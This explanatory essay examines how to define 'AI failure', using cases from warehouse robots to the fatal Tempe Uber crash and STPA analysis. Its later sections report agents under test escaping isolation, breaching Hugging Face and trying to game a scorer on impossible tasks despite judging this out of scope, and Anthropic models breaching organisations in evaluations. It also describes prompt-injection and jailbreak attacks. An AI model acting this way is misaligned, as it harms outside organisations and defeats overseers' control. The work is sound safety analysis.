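Impossible tasks are the hardest to reconcile with a definition based on wrong outputs. Raji and colleagues see no logical basis for claiming that software can infer criminality from appearance. When such software labels somebody a likely criminal, no better model could have given the right answer, because a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal. Predictive policing, which tries to forecast where crimes will occur or who will be involved, is impossible in practice because it would need accurate data on when and where crimes happen,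 and police records also reflect where officers patrol and which victims report crimes.

A policing model could predict those records accurately, and so be correct by its test data, yet still be misleading about crime. The warehouse firm has the same problem with its pallets, but it can correct 300 labels, while nobody can correct the crime figures. Calling each bad forecast a failure would also miss the main point, that the police should not have bought the system.

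Some other cases are hard to judge because people disagree about the facts. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for students in Britain who had paid someone else to sit their English exams. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, but only a fraction of them by disproving the accusation of cheating.

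Raji and colleagues call this a design failure, because the system put catching cheats ahead of protecting innocent students. They admit they can't be sure its developers trained it to do that. If the developers did, they chose to accept some false accusations, which makes those accusations harder to call unintended. Each one was still incorrect, and losing a visa is a serious harm.

The communication failures barely concern the model. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition service to compare photographs of members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon answered that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but it had been promoting the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%. The same component could look adequate or dangerous depending on a setting that some police customers did not know they had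 to change. Raji and colleagues classify this as a failure of the product, which makes sense for consumer protection. Under Gao and colleagues' definition, it counts as an AI failure only because the component also produced false matches, and only when a false match led to harm.

### Failure, limitation and malfunction

Ahmadi and colleagues try to distinguish failure from other shortcomings. In their terms, a system fails if it does something other than what its makers intend, or does nothing. It has a limitation if they intend it to do two things and it does only one. It has a disadvantage if it does what they intend, but in a way that has undesirable aspects.

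These definitions work well for the CoastRunners boat, which was supposed to race and went round in circles. The cart is less clear, because its behaviour can correctly be described as both a limitation and a failure. Its makers intended it to avoid boxes and pallets, but it avoids only boxes, which is a limitation. When it meets a pallet, it reports floor when it should report an obstacle, which is a failure. The limitation is a lasting property of the model, and the failure happens when a pallet exposes it, much as a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in ISO 21448. A manufacturer can therefore disclose a limitation in the product's manual, and the product can still fail because of it.

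The medicine chatbot in the first table has only a disadvantage, because its makers wanted it to answer such questions. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude disadvantages from their review. Gao and colleagues would include the chatbot's answer if it led to immediate harm, because they count "unsafe" behaviour as wrong.

Shorter definitions leave more open to interpretation. Ahmadi and colleagues quote Williams and Yampolskiy as defining an AI failure as the "Malfunctioning of an AI system". This fits a model that crashes or outputs gibberish, but not a boat that does exactly what its reward specified. It doesn't fit a weapon either, because a weapon can kill when it functions correctly. Williams and Yampolskiy themselves observe that such a machine is more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions. To apply their definition, someone must first decide what counts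 as proper functioning, which is no easier than deciding what the designers intended.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, starts from the safety-engineering definition of a failure mode as the specific way in which a system departs from its intended function. But its failure modes also include inadequate oversight and breaches of governance rules, which are failings of organisations. Intended function can cover these if the "system" includes the company that runs the software. It can't cover them in the definition of Gao and colleagues, because that definition concerns the behaviour of the AI component.

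### Which adjective does most of the work?

We can compare the three adjectives by removing each in turn and seeing which cases the definition no longer covers, given that it also requires harm.

Removing "incorrect" from the definition would change little, because a false answer that hurts somebody is almost always unintended by the designers as well. The word is useful mainly because it is the easiest of the three to apply. Where a right answer exists, two people who check the output independently will usually agree on whether it is correct.

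Removing "unsafe" from the definition would exclude a few important cases. It would exclude the medicine chatbot, and it might exclude a system whose designers knowingly accepted harm to other people, as the developers of the exam software may have done. A company could then avoid the definition by showing that its product had worked as planned.

The definition relies mainly on the word "unintended", which covers both ordinary mistakes and behaviour that satisfies every written standard, such as reward hacking or a report that agrees with bad labels. Written standards for learned components are usually incomplete, so people often have to judge behaviour by what the designers intended.

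The term "unintended" excludes too little. Hardly any developer wants an accident, so afterwards almost any behaviour that contributed to one looks unintended. ISO uses a stricter idea. It equates a car's intended functionality with its specified functionality, and its definition of intended behaviour allows for the known limits of the technology. A software team could similarly write down, before release, what a component is for and which errors it will accept. But then the warehouse firm could add "does not detect low pallets" to the cart's manual, and the next collision would arguably no longer be unintended. It would still be unsafe, which is a good reason to keep "unsafe" in the definition.

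## Do mistakes, surprises and attacks belong together?

Suppose a worker breaks a toe because a warehouse cart misidentified a pallet as floor. The cause might be bad labels in the training data, a change in the lighting, or a saboteur who tampered with the training photographs. Gao and colleagues would call the result an AI failure in each case, since their definition covers mistakes, surprises and attacks. Using a single category makes injuries easier to count, but it may be less useful for preventing them, since more careful labelling would not stop a saboteur.

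### How each kind of failure comes about

Accidental mistakes often begin in training, which adjusts a model to reduce its average error across all examples. A rare kind of example has little effect on that average, so a model can get it wrong nearly every time and still score well. Scott and Yampolskiy mention an online international beauty contest that used an AI judge in the hope of avoiding human bias. Only one of the 44 winners had dark skin, and commentators suspected that the training data contained few dark-skinned faces. The count doesn't prove this, because it may reflect who entered, but the explanation is plausible and involves no attacker.

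Unpredictable environments cause trouble because a model learns in one set of conditions and then works in another, a difference engineers call a distribution shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of several such shifts in *WILDS*. In one test, they trained a model to detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals. It was right about 93% of the time on other images from those hospitals, but only about 70% on images from a hospital it had not seen. Slides from different hospitals can look different for reasons unrelated to cancer.

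Mistakes and surprises are hard to separate. If the training data contains few dark faces, a dark face is unlike most of that data, so the beauty contest could count as either.

Attackers look for inputs that make a component misbehave. A common method against language models is prompt injection, which places instructions in text that the model will read. The model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. This matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools to do things like send emails or run programs. *AgentDoG* (2026), a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory study of safeguards for agents, describes two forms of the attack. In direct injection, the malicious instructions are inside an otherwise harmless prompt. In indirect injection, they are in a web page, document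 or screenshot that the agent encounters while working, so the user may be the victim.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people used such attacks to try to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings, for example by giving out private data. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The researchers then tested 19 models with attacks from the competition, and nearly all of the models carried out most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

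An attacker can make up for a 3% success rate by trying again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-thirty chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 97%.

### The case for one category

The simplest argument for a single category is that the injured person suffers the same harm whatever the cause. Also, when the first report of a collision arrives, the developer may not be able to tell whether bad labels or sabotage caused it. A team that must classify the cause before recording the event may record nothing.

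Gao and colleagues also rely on *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), which argues that a safety mechanism is not functional unless it can withstand malevolent people. This is a sensible view. If a chatbot's filter blocks dangerous medical advice only when users don't try to get around it, most people would say the filter doesn't work.

However, the paper gives limited support to Gao and colleagues. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker make the claim in passing, as an implication of an earlier paper on malevolent AI. They are most concerned with superintelligent systems, where a single failure could be irrecoverable. They want no attack on such a system ever to succeed, but they say this is unachievable because every security system eventually fails. Taken literally, the two claims together mean that no safety mechanism is functional. The paper therefore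 gives a reason to design against attacks, but its list of past AI failures keeps attacks and mistakes apart by leaving out failures due to hacking or other intentional causes.

A better argument for one category is that many real cases have mixed causes. Scott and Yampolskiy describe the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% for 36 minutes. They attribute it to trading programs that were unprepared for large volumes of malicious, strategically placed trades, and they classify the crash as both accidental and malicious.

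Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 to learn from people on Twitter, is also hard to classify. It was posting racist messages within hours. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker include it in their list, even though the list excludes intentional causes. Scott and Yampolskiy classify it as accidental. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, use it to illustrate a grey area, in which casual users feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Anyone who separates attacks from accidents has to decide how malicious a user must be for such inputs to count as an attack.

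### The case for two

Qi and colleagues describe safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. A security failure can lead to a safety problem, as when an attacker corrupts the cart's model and the cart breaks someone's toe as a result.

One of the differences they describe between safety and security is mathematical. Let L(θ, x) be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with weights θ does on an input x. To reduce accidents, developers choose the weights that make the average loss small over D, the range of inputs they expect:

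minimise over θ: the average of L(θ, x), for x drawn from D

To resist an attacker, they have to make the worst loss small over A, the set of inputs that the attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ, x), for x in A

A model can do very well by the first measure and very badly by the second. Suppose the cart's model classifies a box as floor in one frame out of a million, when the box happens to carry a certain pattern. A test on 1,000 random frames has about a 0.1% chance of including such a frame, and the firm might reasonably accept the risk. But a saboteur who discovers the pattern can print it on every box. Qi and colleagues write that an attacker might exploit a flaw 100% of the time even if it is triggered by accident only one time in a million.

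Engineers can use past data to estimate how often accidents happen, although rare events can still surprise them. The endurance runs and hourly limits in the car standard ISO 21448 depend on such estimates being possible. Attackers change their methods when the defences change, so last year's frequency of attacks is weak evidence of next year's.

This affects how researchers judge a safeguard. In security research, one successful attack can discredit a defence. Yet a defence that a determined attacker can bypass may still prevent many accidents, and a team that cared only about attackers might discard it. Qi and colleagues cite a finding that one such defence against hostile changes to images still made classifiers more robust to common kinds of image corruption.

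Security may be neglected in favour of safety more often than the reverse. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of attacks on AI. They also note that US regulators already had a framework for managing safety risks in medical devices, but had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity.

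The cause of a failure can also affect who is liable for it. Qi and colleagues write that in the United States, a company that put no safeguards on a model might be liable for the resulting harm. If it had followed best practice and users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, a court might find that the company did not cause the harm. The law is unsettled, partly because nobody has established what counts as reasonable protection against such attacks.

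Gao and colleagues present the paper by Qi and colleagues as an argument for formally separating safety and security, which slightly overstates the disagreement. Qi and colleagues want managers to deal with both, whatever definitions they use, and distinguish the two so that nobody forgets either one. A broad definition of AI failure is compatible with this aim, as long as people who use it also record the cause of each failure.

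*AgentDoG* offers a way to do this by separately describing where the risk came from, how the agent misbehaved and what harm resulted. The paper objects to lists that put "prompt injection" next to "unauthorised access", because the first is a source of risk and the second may be its result, so one event can belong under both. Safety and security lists overlap in a similar way because security lists tend to focus on threats and safety lists on harmful outcomes. With separate entries for source, behaviour and harm, the cart's collision is one event whether the labels were careless or malicious.

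### Whose intention counts?

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Microsoft researchers and their co-authors (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simple division of failures by cause. They call a failure intentional if an active adversary is trying to subvert the system, whether to make it misclassify something, to infer private training data or to steal the algorithm. A failure is unintentional if the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) adopted the division in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, which gives guidance to US national security agencies, and counted distribution shift and reward hacking as unintentional.

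The two definitions leave a gap. When a tumour detector misses a tumour on an unfamiliar slide, there is no adversary, but the answer isn't formally correct either. Under a strict reading, the most ordinary kind of AI mistake is therefore neither intentional nor unintentional. Siva Kumar and colleagues probably did not mean to exclude such mistakes, and readers have sensibly taken "unintentional" to cover every failure without an attacker.

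Scott and Yampolskiy, also writing in 2019, use four levels of what they call agency, the degree of human intention behind a failure. The table shows each level beside the closest Microsoft category.

| Level of agency | Meaning | One of their cases | Closest Microsoft category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental | Nobody foresaw the failure or could reasonably have done so | An Amazon Alexa device recorded a private conversation and sent it to a random contact | Unintentional |
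| Negligent | Nobody foresaw it, but somebody could have | Traffic cameras in New Orleans issued speeding tickets to parked cars | Unintentional |
| Intentional | Somebody caused it deliberately, but without malice | Uber showed users' identities and locations on a screen at a launch party | None |
| Malicious | Somebody set out to cause harm | People used fake pictures of pizza to get points from a Domino's app | Intentional |

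Microsoft's scheme uses "intentional" to refer to an attacker, while Scott and Yampolskiy use it to refer to people who acted deliberately but meant no harm, often the system's own operators. This second group matters because a company can cause harm by doing exactly what it planned.

The distinction between accidental and negligent failures is the most useful addition. It depends on whether the developers should have known better, so the same failure can change category over time. The first developer whose agent obeyed instructions hidden in a web page might fairly have called it an accident, but the risk is now well known, and releasing an unprotected agent today would be negligent. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that their classifications of agency are partly subjective, and a few seem too lenient. They class Tay as an accident, although its developers might have foreseen what Twitter users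 would teach it.

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) replaces categories based on intent with safety failures and security failures. The company based its list largely on interviews, threat modelling with other companies and its own early experience. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises the list after a year of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The newer categories avoid the question of intent, but they still overlap, since a prompt injection that empties somebody's bank account is both a security failure and a safety failure.

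### Exploiting a component and misusing one that works

Gao and colleagues' definition covers an attack only if it makes the AI component misbehave. A criminal who uses a translation model to put fraudulent letters into fluent French is misusing the model, but the translation is accurate, and the harm comes from what the criminal does with it. The people who fooled the Domino's app with pictures of fake pizza exploited it by making it misbehave, because the app was supposed to recognise real pizza.

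Scott and Yampolskiy count both attacks on software and harmful uses of it as AI failures. They classify the pizza app as "malicious", along with faked videos that could automate blackmail, although software that makes such videos may be working perfectly. They also list scooters that hackers altered to display obscene messages, though the attack may not have involved an AI component. Gao and colleagues' incident label "malicious use" also covers both attacks and harmful uses.

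An investigator can tell exploitation from misuse by asking what the component was supposed to do with the input it received, which depends on what the developers promised. Suppose a company releases an image generator that draws anything on request, and somebody uses it to make a humiliating fake picture of a colleague. This is misuse, because the generator worked as intended. The company then adds a filter against pictures of real people, and somebody tricks the filter to get the same picture. This is exploitation, because the generator failed to refuse a request it was supposed to refuse.

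The picture and the harm are the same, but only the more careful company has an exploited component on its record. If a count of AI failures excluded all misuse, companies would therefore look better for promising nothing. The word "unsafe" in Gao and colleagues' definition can prevent this, if it applies to a generator that should have had a filter. It should not apply to the translation model, which could hardly refuse every letter that might be dishonest.

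Security researchers would count a broken safeguard as a failure even if no harm followed. Critics of research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, say that the models' instructions for building bombs are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that a jailbreak is a security failure even if the instructions are useless, because the safeguard was meant to work and did not. Under Gao and colleagues' definition, the jailbreak becomes an AI failure only when harm follows. That makes sense for a record of accidents, but a security team would want to fix the safeguard before any harm occurs.

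### A breach without a human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that supplies models to many downstream developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see what the models could do, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

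The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside a service for downloading software. The agents also used that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, using weaknesses in its systems and login details that other people had left exposed online.

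For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. The agents expected the program to check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

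METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not question the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. However, they had access to the attacking agents' written reasoning, so they are a better source on motives than early news coverage. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating, but METR later found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway.

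The breach meets Gao and colleagues' definition of an AI failure because OpenAI did not intend it, it was plainly unsafe, and it immediately harmed Hugging Face. Its cause is much harder to classify.

No human attacked the AI components, and the weaknesses the agents exploited were in ordinary software, so this was not exploitation of a component in Gao and colleagues' sense. An unpredictable environment fits better, because OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and says the message board took the models outside the conditions of their training. But training also contributed. It had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings and getting around restrictions, and this behaviour became more common in one of the training runs behind the main model. So the breach was partly an accidental mistake in training and partly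 a surprise.

The messages complicate the claim that no component was attacked. OpenAI says some of them caused other models to deviate from their goals. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them quickly joined in. This resembles indirect prompt injection, because text an agent found in its environment drew it away from its task. But the text came from other agents under test, and no person had planted it.

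Microsoft's 2019 definitions don't fit the breach. The failure was not intentional in Microsoft's sense, because no adversary was subverting the models. It was not unintentional either, because that category requires a formally correct outcome. Breaking into Hugging Face wasn't part of the task, and METR never saw the agents find a general way past the scorer.

Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme does better because it focuses on the people responsible. OpenAI denied that the models had any malicious intent, but the scheme counts only human intentions, and nobody at OpenAI set out to harm Hugging Face. Its staff had deliberately asked the models to attack software, but only the test programs. This leaves accident and negligence, and the evidence favours negligence. In late May, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym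 run, which they decided they did not need to stop. After further trouble, OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, then resumed cyber evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

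Qi and colleagues treat accidents as random failures whose average rate a developer can estimate, and an adversary as someone who searches for the weakest point. The breach also weakens this distinction, because the component itself did the searching, although nobody involved was malicious. Nor were the agents' failures independent. When one agent found working Hugging Face login details on 10 July, it posted them on the message board, where hundreds of others could use them.

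Average rates are still useful to developers. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym if they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But it also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks or more time to reason, so a low rate on short, solvable tasks would be poor evidence of how agents would behave on a long, impossible one.

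For prevention, then, whether anyone was malicious matters less than whether anything was searching for a way through. A firm can plan for mislabelled pallets by estimating how often they occur, but it has to plan for the worst case when a saboteur or a persistent agent can keep trying. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue the goals their developers intended) as a failure of security. To address both, the company plans to change how it trains its models and to use several independent barriers, so that an agent that gets past one still has to defeat the others.

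## Can harm occur when no AI component fails?

Suppose the warehouse firm corrects its labels, and the cart's model learns to recognise low pallets. The firm requires the model to report an obstacle within half a second of the cart coming within two metres of it, and the brakes to stop the cart within one and a half metres. Both parts pass their tests. But the cart travels at two metres per second. It covers one metre before the model reports a pallet and needs another one and a half metres to stop, so it hits the pallet, which was only two metres away.

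The model's report was correct and on time, and the brakes worked, but nobody had added up the distances. No AI component seems to have misbehaved, so Gao and colleagues' definition probably excludes this collision. Someone could call the report unsafe because it came too late to prevent the collision, but the same report would be early enough on a slower cart.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

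Leveson argues that safety depends on how the parts of a system work together, so engineers can't establish it by checking each part alone. She distinguishes safety from reliability, which is how consistently a part does what its specification requires. A model that reports an obstacle in every frame is unreliable, but its cart would never move, so it would never run into anyone. The cart in the example above is dangerous even though both parts are reliable.

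One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software responded by shutting down the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The software met its requirements, which did not include ignoring such signals, although the legs were known to produce them.

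Khlaaf applies similar reasoning to AI. She argues that even a system that works as its makers intend needs a separate check for harm. She also warns against borrowing methods designed for hardware, where parts break at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, because a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Looking for defects one part at a time also misses failures that emerge only in the whole system.

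Whether harm occurs can depend on the setting as well as on the other parts of the system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit its force. In the factory the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

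Some standards let engineers analyse a part before they know where it will be used, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric car motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, and the analysis has to cover every arrangement. A downloaded language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

### How STAMP and STPA work

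Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control rather than tracing an accident back through a chain of failures. A system has safety constraints, such as "the cart must always be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle", and an accident happens when the system's controllers don't enforce them adequately. These controllers include software, operators, managers and regulators.

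Each controller gives commands, receives feedback, and relies on a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, and a program's may be a few stored values. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. The Mars lander's software, for example, had a stored value that meant "landed" while the craft was still in the air.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a four-step method for finding such problems before an accident. The warehouse firm could apply it to its cart.

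The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury to a worker, and then the hazards that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the cart is closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance. To turn this hazard into a constraint, somebody would have had to add up the distances.

Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. The route planner commands the motor and brakes. The camera model gives the planner feedback about the aisle. A supervisor sets the speed limit, and managers set the supervisor's delivery targets.

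Third, they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four ways, shown here for the command to brake:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the cart |
| --- | --- |
| The controller does not give it when it is needed | The planner does not brake for a pallet |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The planner brakes hard for a shadow, and a tall load topples |
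| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner brakes when the pallet is already too close |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The planner releases the brakes while the cart is still rolling |

Fourth, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could arise, or why a safe command might have no effect. The planner might brake too late because the model classified the pallet as floor. It might also brake too late because the supervisor raised the speed limit without knowing what stopping distance the engineers had assumed. Or the planner might send the brake command in time, but worn brakes might make it ineffective. Only the first scenario involves an AI failure.

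STPA doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, and it needs people who understand the whole system. A downstream developer may know little about how the model was trained, but usually knows more than the model's makers about what the model is connected to, and the second step requires that knowledge.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about what analysis can achieve. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise it, his 1984 theory of "normal accidents" holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts both interact in ways too complex for operators to understand and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly affects others. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that adding AI makes systems harder to understand and such accidents more common.

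Critics reply that some organisations run complex, dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. Even if an accident is inevitable in theory, the system may also go out of use before it happens. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two views. On this account, organisations can start out reliable and become less so as everyday practice drifts away from written procedures, and engineers can look for that drift.

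### What failed in Tempe?

The fatal Uber crash that Scott and Yampolskiy count as an AI failure happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber was testing its own automated driving system in a Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

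| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary, then predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the same two predictions |
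| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then predicted travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

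The perception software was wrong throughout, because it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. But the car had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, and the wrong label did not have to be fatal. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not use her movement across the road to predict where she was going. The classifier was probably a learned component, but the rule that discarded her history worked as intended and looks like an ordinary design decision.

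The NTSB report is not entirely clear about why the classification failed. According to one passage, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the system was not designed to account for jaywalkers. According to another, the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing there. The missing requirement helped cause the wrong label if the first passage is right, while under the second it would have made her path harder to predict even with the right label. Either way, Uber should have expected the situation, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had been trained to deal with jaywalkers.

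Braking was a separate problem. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not warn the operator when this wait began. After that second, it braked hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the human operator as the primary safeguard in such emergencies.

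Uber also limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, and these limits mattered as well as the one-second wait. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking to those limits without the wait would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With that change, the impact speed would have been under 25 mph.

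The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's design switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test found that a standard car of this model either avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

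The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had made inattention more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but Uber rarely checked the recordings, even though it had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation and tend to become less attentive as it becomes more reliable.

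The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB makes these findings to help prevent crashes, and does not assign blame or liability.

In STAMP's terms, several controllers relied on safeguards that were not working. The braking software depended on an attentive operator, the operator relied on the car, and Uber had too little feedback to know that its operators were distracted. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so checking only for reported faults would have missed these problems.

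The Tempe crash counts as an AI failure under Gao and colleagues' definition, so it is not an example of harm without one. The perception software was wrong, the woman died seconds later, and the definition does not require the component to be the only cause. But the label covers only the perception error, which is one part of the explanation. Improving only the classifier would still have left a car that waited a second before braking and relied on one poorly supervised person as its main safeguard.

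### Where does an agent's AI component end?

Engineers could at least separate perception from braking in the Tempe car. An agent is harder to divide into components because the model's output determines which tools the agent uses, and the results go back into the model. Ordinary code, often from a third-party framework, passes messages between the model and the tools and stores the agent's memory.

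For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 bug reports and code changes from 40 agentic AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They sampled 385 faults from these and sorted them into 34 types under four main headings.

| Part of the agent | Faults | One of their examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | An agent repeated tool calls because its framework and the model's provider handled streamed replies differently |
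| Context and memory | 67 | An agent could not save screenshots because their file names were too long |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | Tool calls failed because their arguments had the wrong structure |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | A framework would not install because it needed a library that was incompatible with the Python version in use |

The four counts add up to 370, although the sample contained 385 faults. Many faults in the largest group, infrastructure, have little to do with AI; for example, no AI component has misbehaved when an agent won't install.

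The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch in data formats, for example when a model produces loosely structured text but the next program expects a strict format. Then it may be impossible to say whether the model or the program is wrong unless somebody has specified what the model should produce. The next most common, at 22%, was a change in outside software that the agent depended on.

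Strange behaviour by an agent also often came from the software around the model. Shah and colleagues found 24 cases in which agents did things like repeat steps or lose track of a conversation, and traced 12 of them to the way the software stored and updated its record of the task. In such cases, the model may have produced a reasonable response to a faulty record, though a user who saw the agent repeat itself would naturally blame the model.

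These figures don't show how often the model is at fault in general. The sample comes from closed bug reports and accepted code changes, mostly in frameworks, so it favours problems that programmers can fix in code, and a model's poor judgement usually can't be fixed that way. One developer told the researchers that many failures are cases "where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong".

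That comment came from a survey of 145 people who build agents, 122 of whom said the list broadly covered the faults they had met (84.1%, though the paper gives 83.8%). The result suggests that developers recognise the categories, but it doesn't show that the proportions are right. Several respondents wanted more about agents that work together, where a correctly formatted message can still change another agent's goal. The messages between agents in the Hugging Face breach may have had this effect.

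Test environments raise a similar problem. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The set-up was wrong, because a test should not give a model a way into an organisation that isn't part of the test. Whether the models also failed depends on their instructions and on what they could infer about their targets.

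If testers tell a model that every computer it can reach is part of the exercise, it is following instructions when it breaks into a real one. But if the model finds clear evidence that the target is real and continues, its behaviour is unsafe and almost certainly unintended. An investigator might find fault with both the model and the test set-up. The event counts as an AI failure under Gao and colleagues' definition only if the model misbehaved, but the three organisations were breached either way.

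### What a developer can repair

The best argument for defining AI failure by component is that developers then know what to test and repair. The Tempe car was unsafe as a system, but a programmer needs to know which part of it to change. A downstream developer can't change Arizona's rules for testing cars and may have no say in how many operators a company employs, but can collect images of people pushing bicycles and measure how often the model misclassifies them.

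The Shah study partly supports this view. Faults in one part of an agent often had recognisable symptoms. For example, 77% of defects in displaying information showed up as errors in the user interface. Runtime errors, in which a task stops partway through, had several causes and were harder to trace. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model's output before it reaches the next tool, which would stop some errors from spreading.

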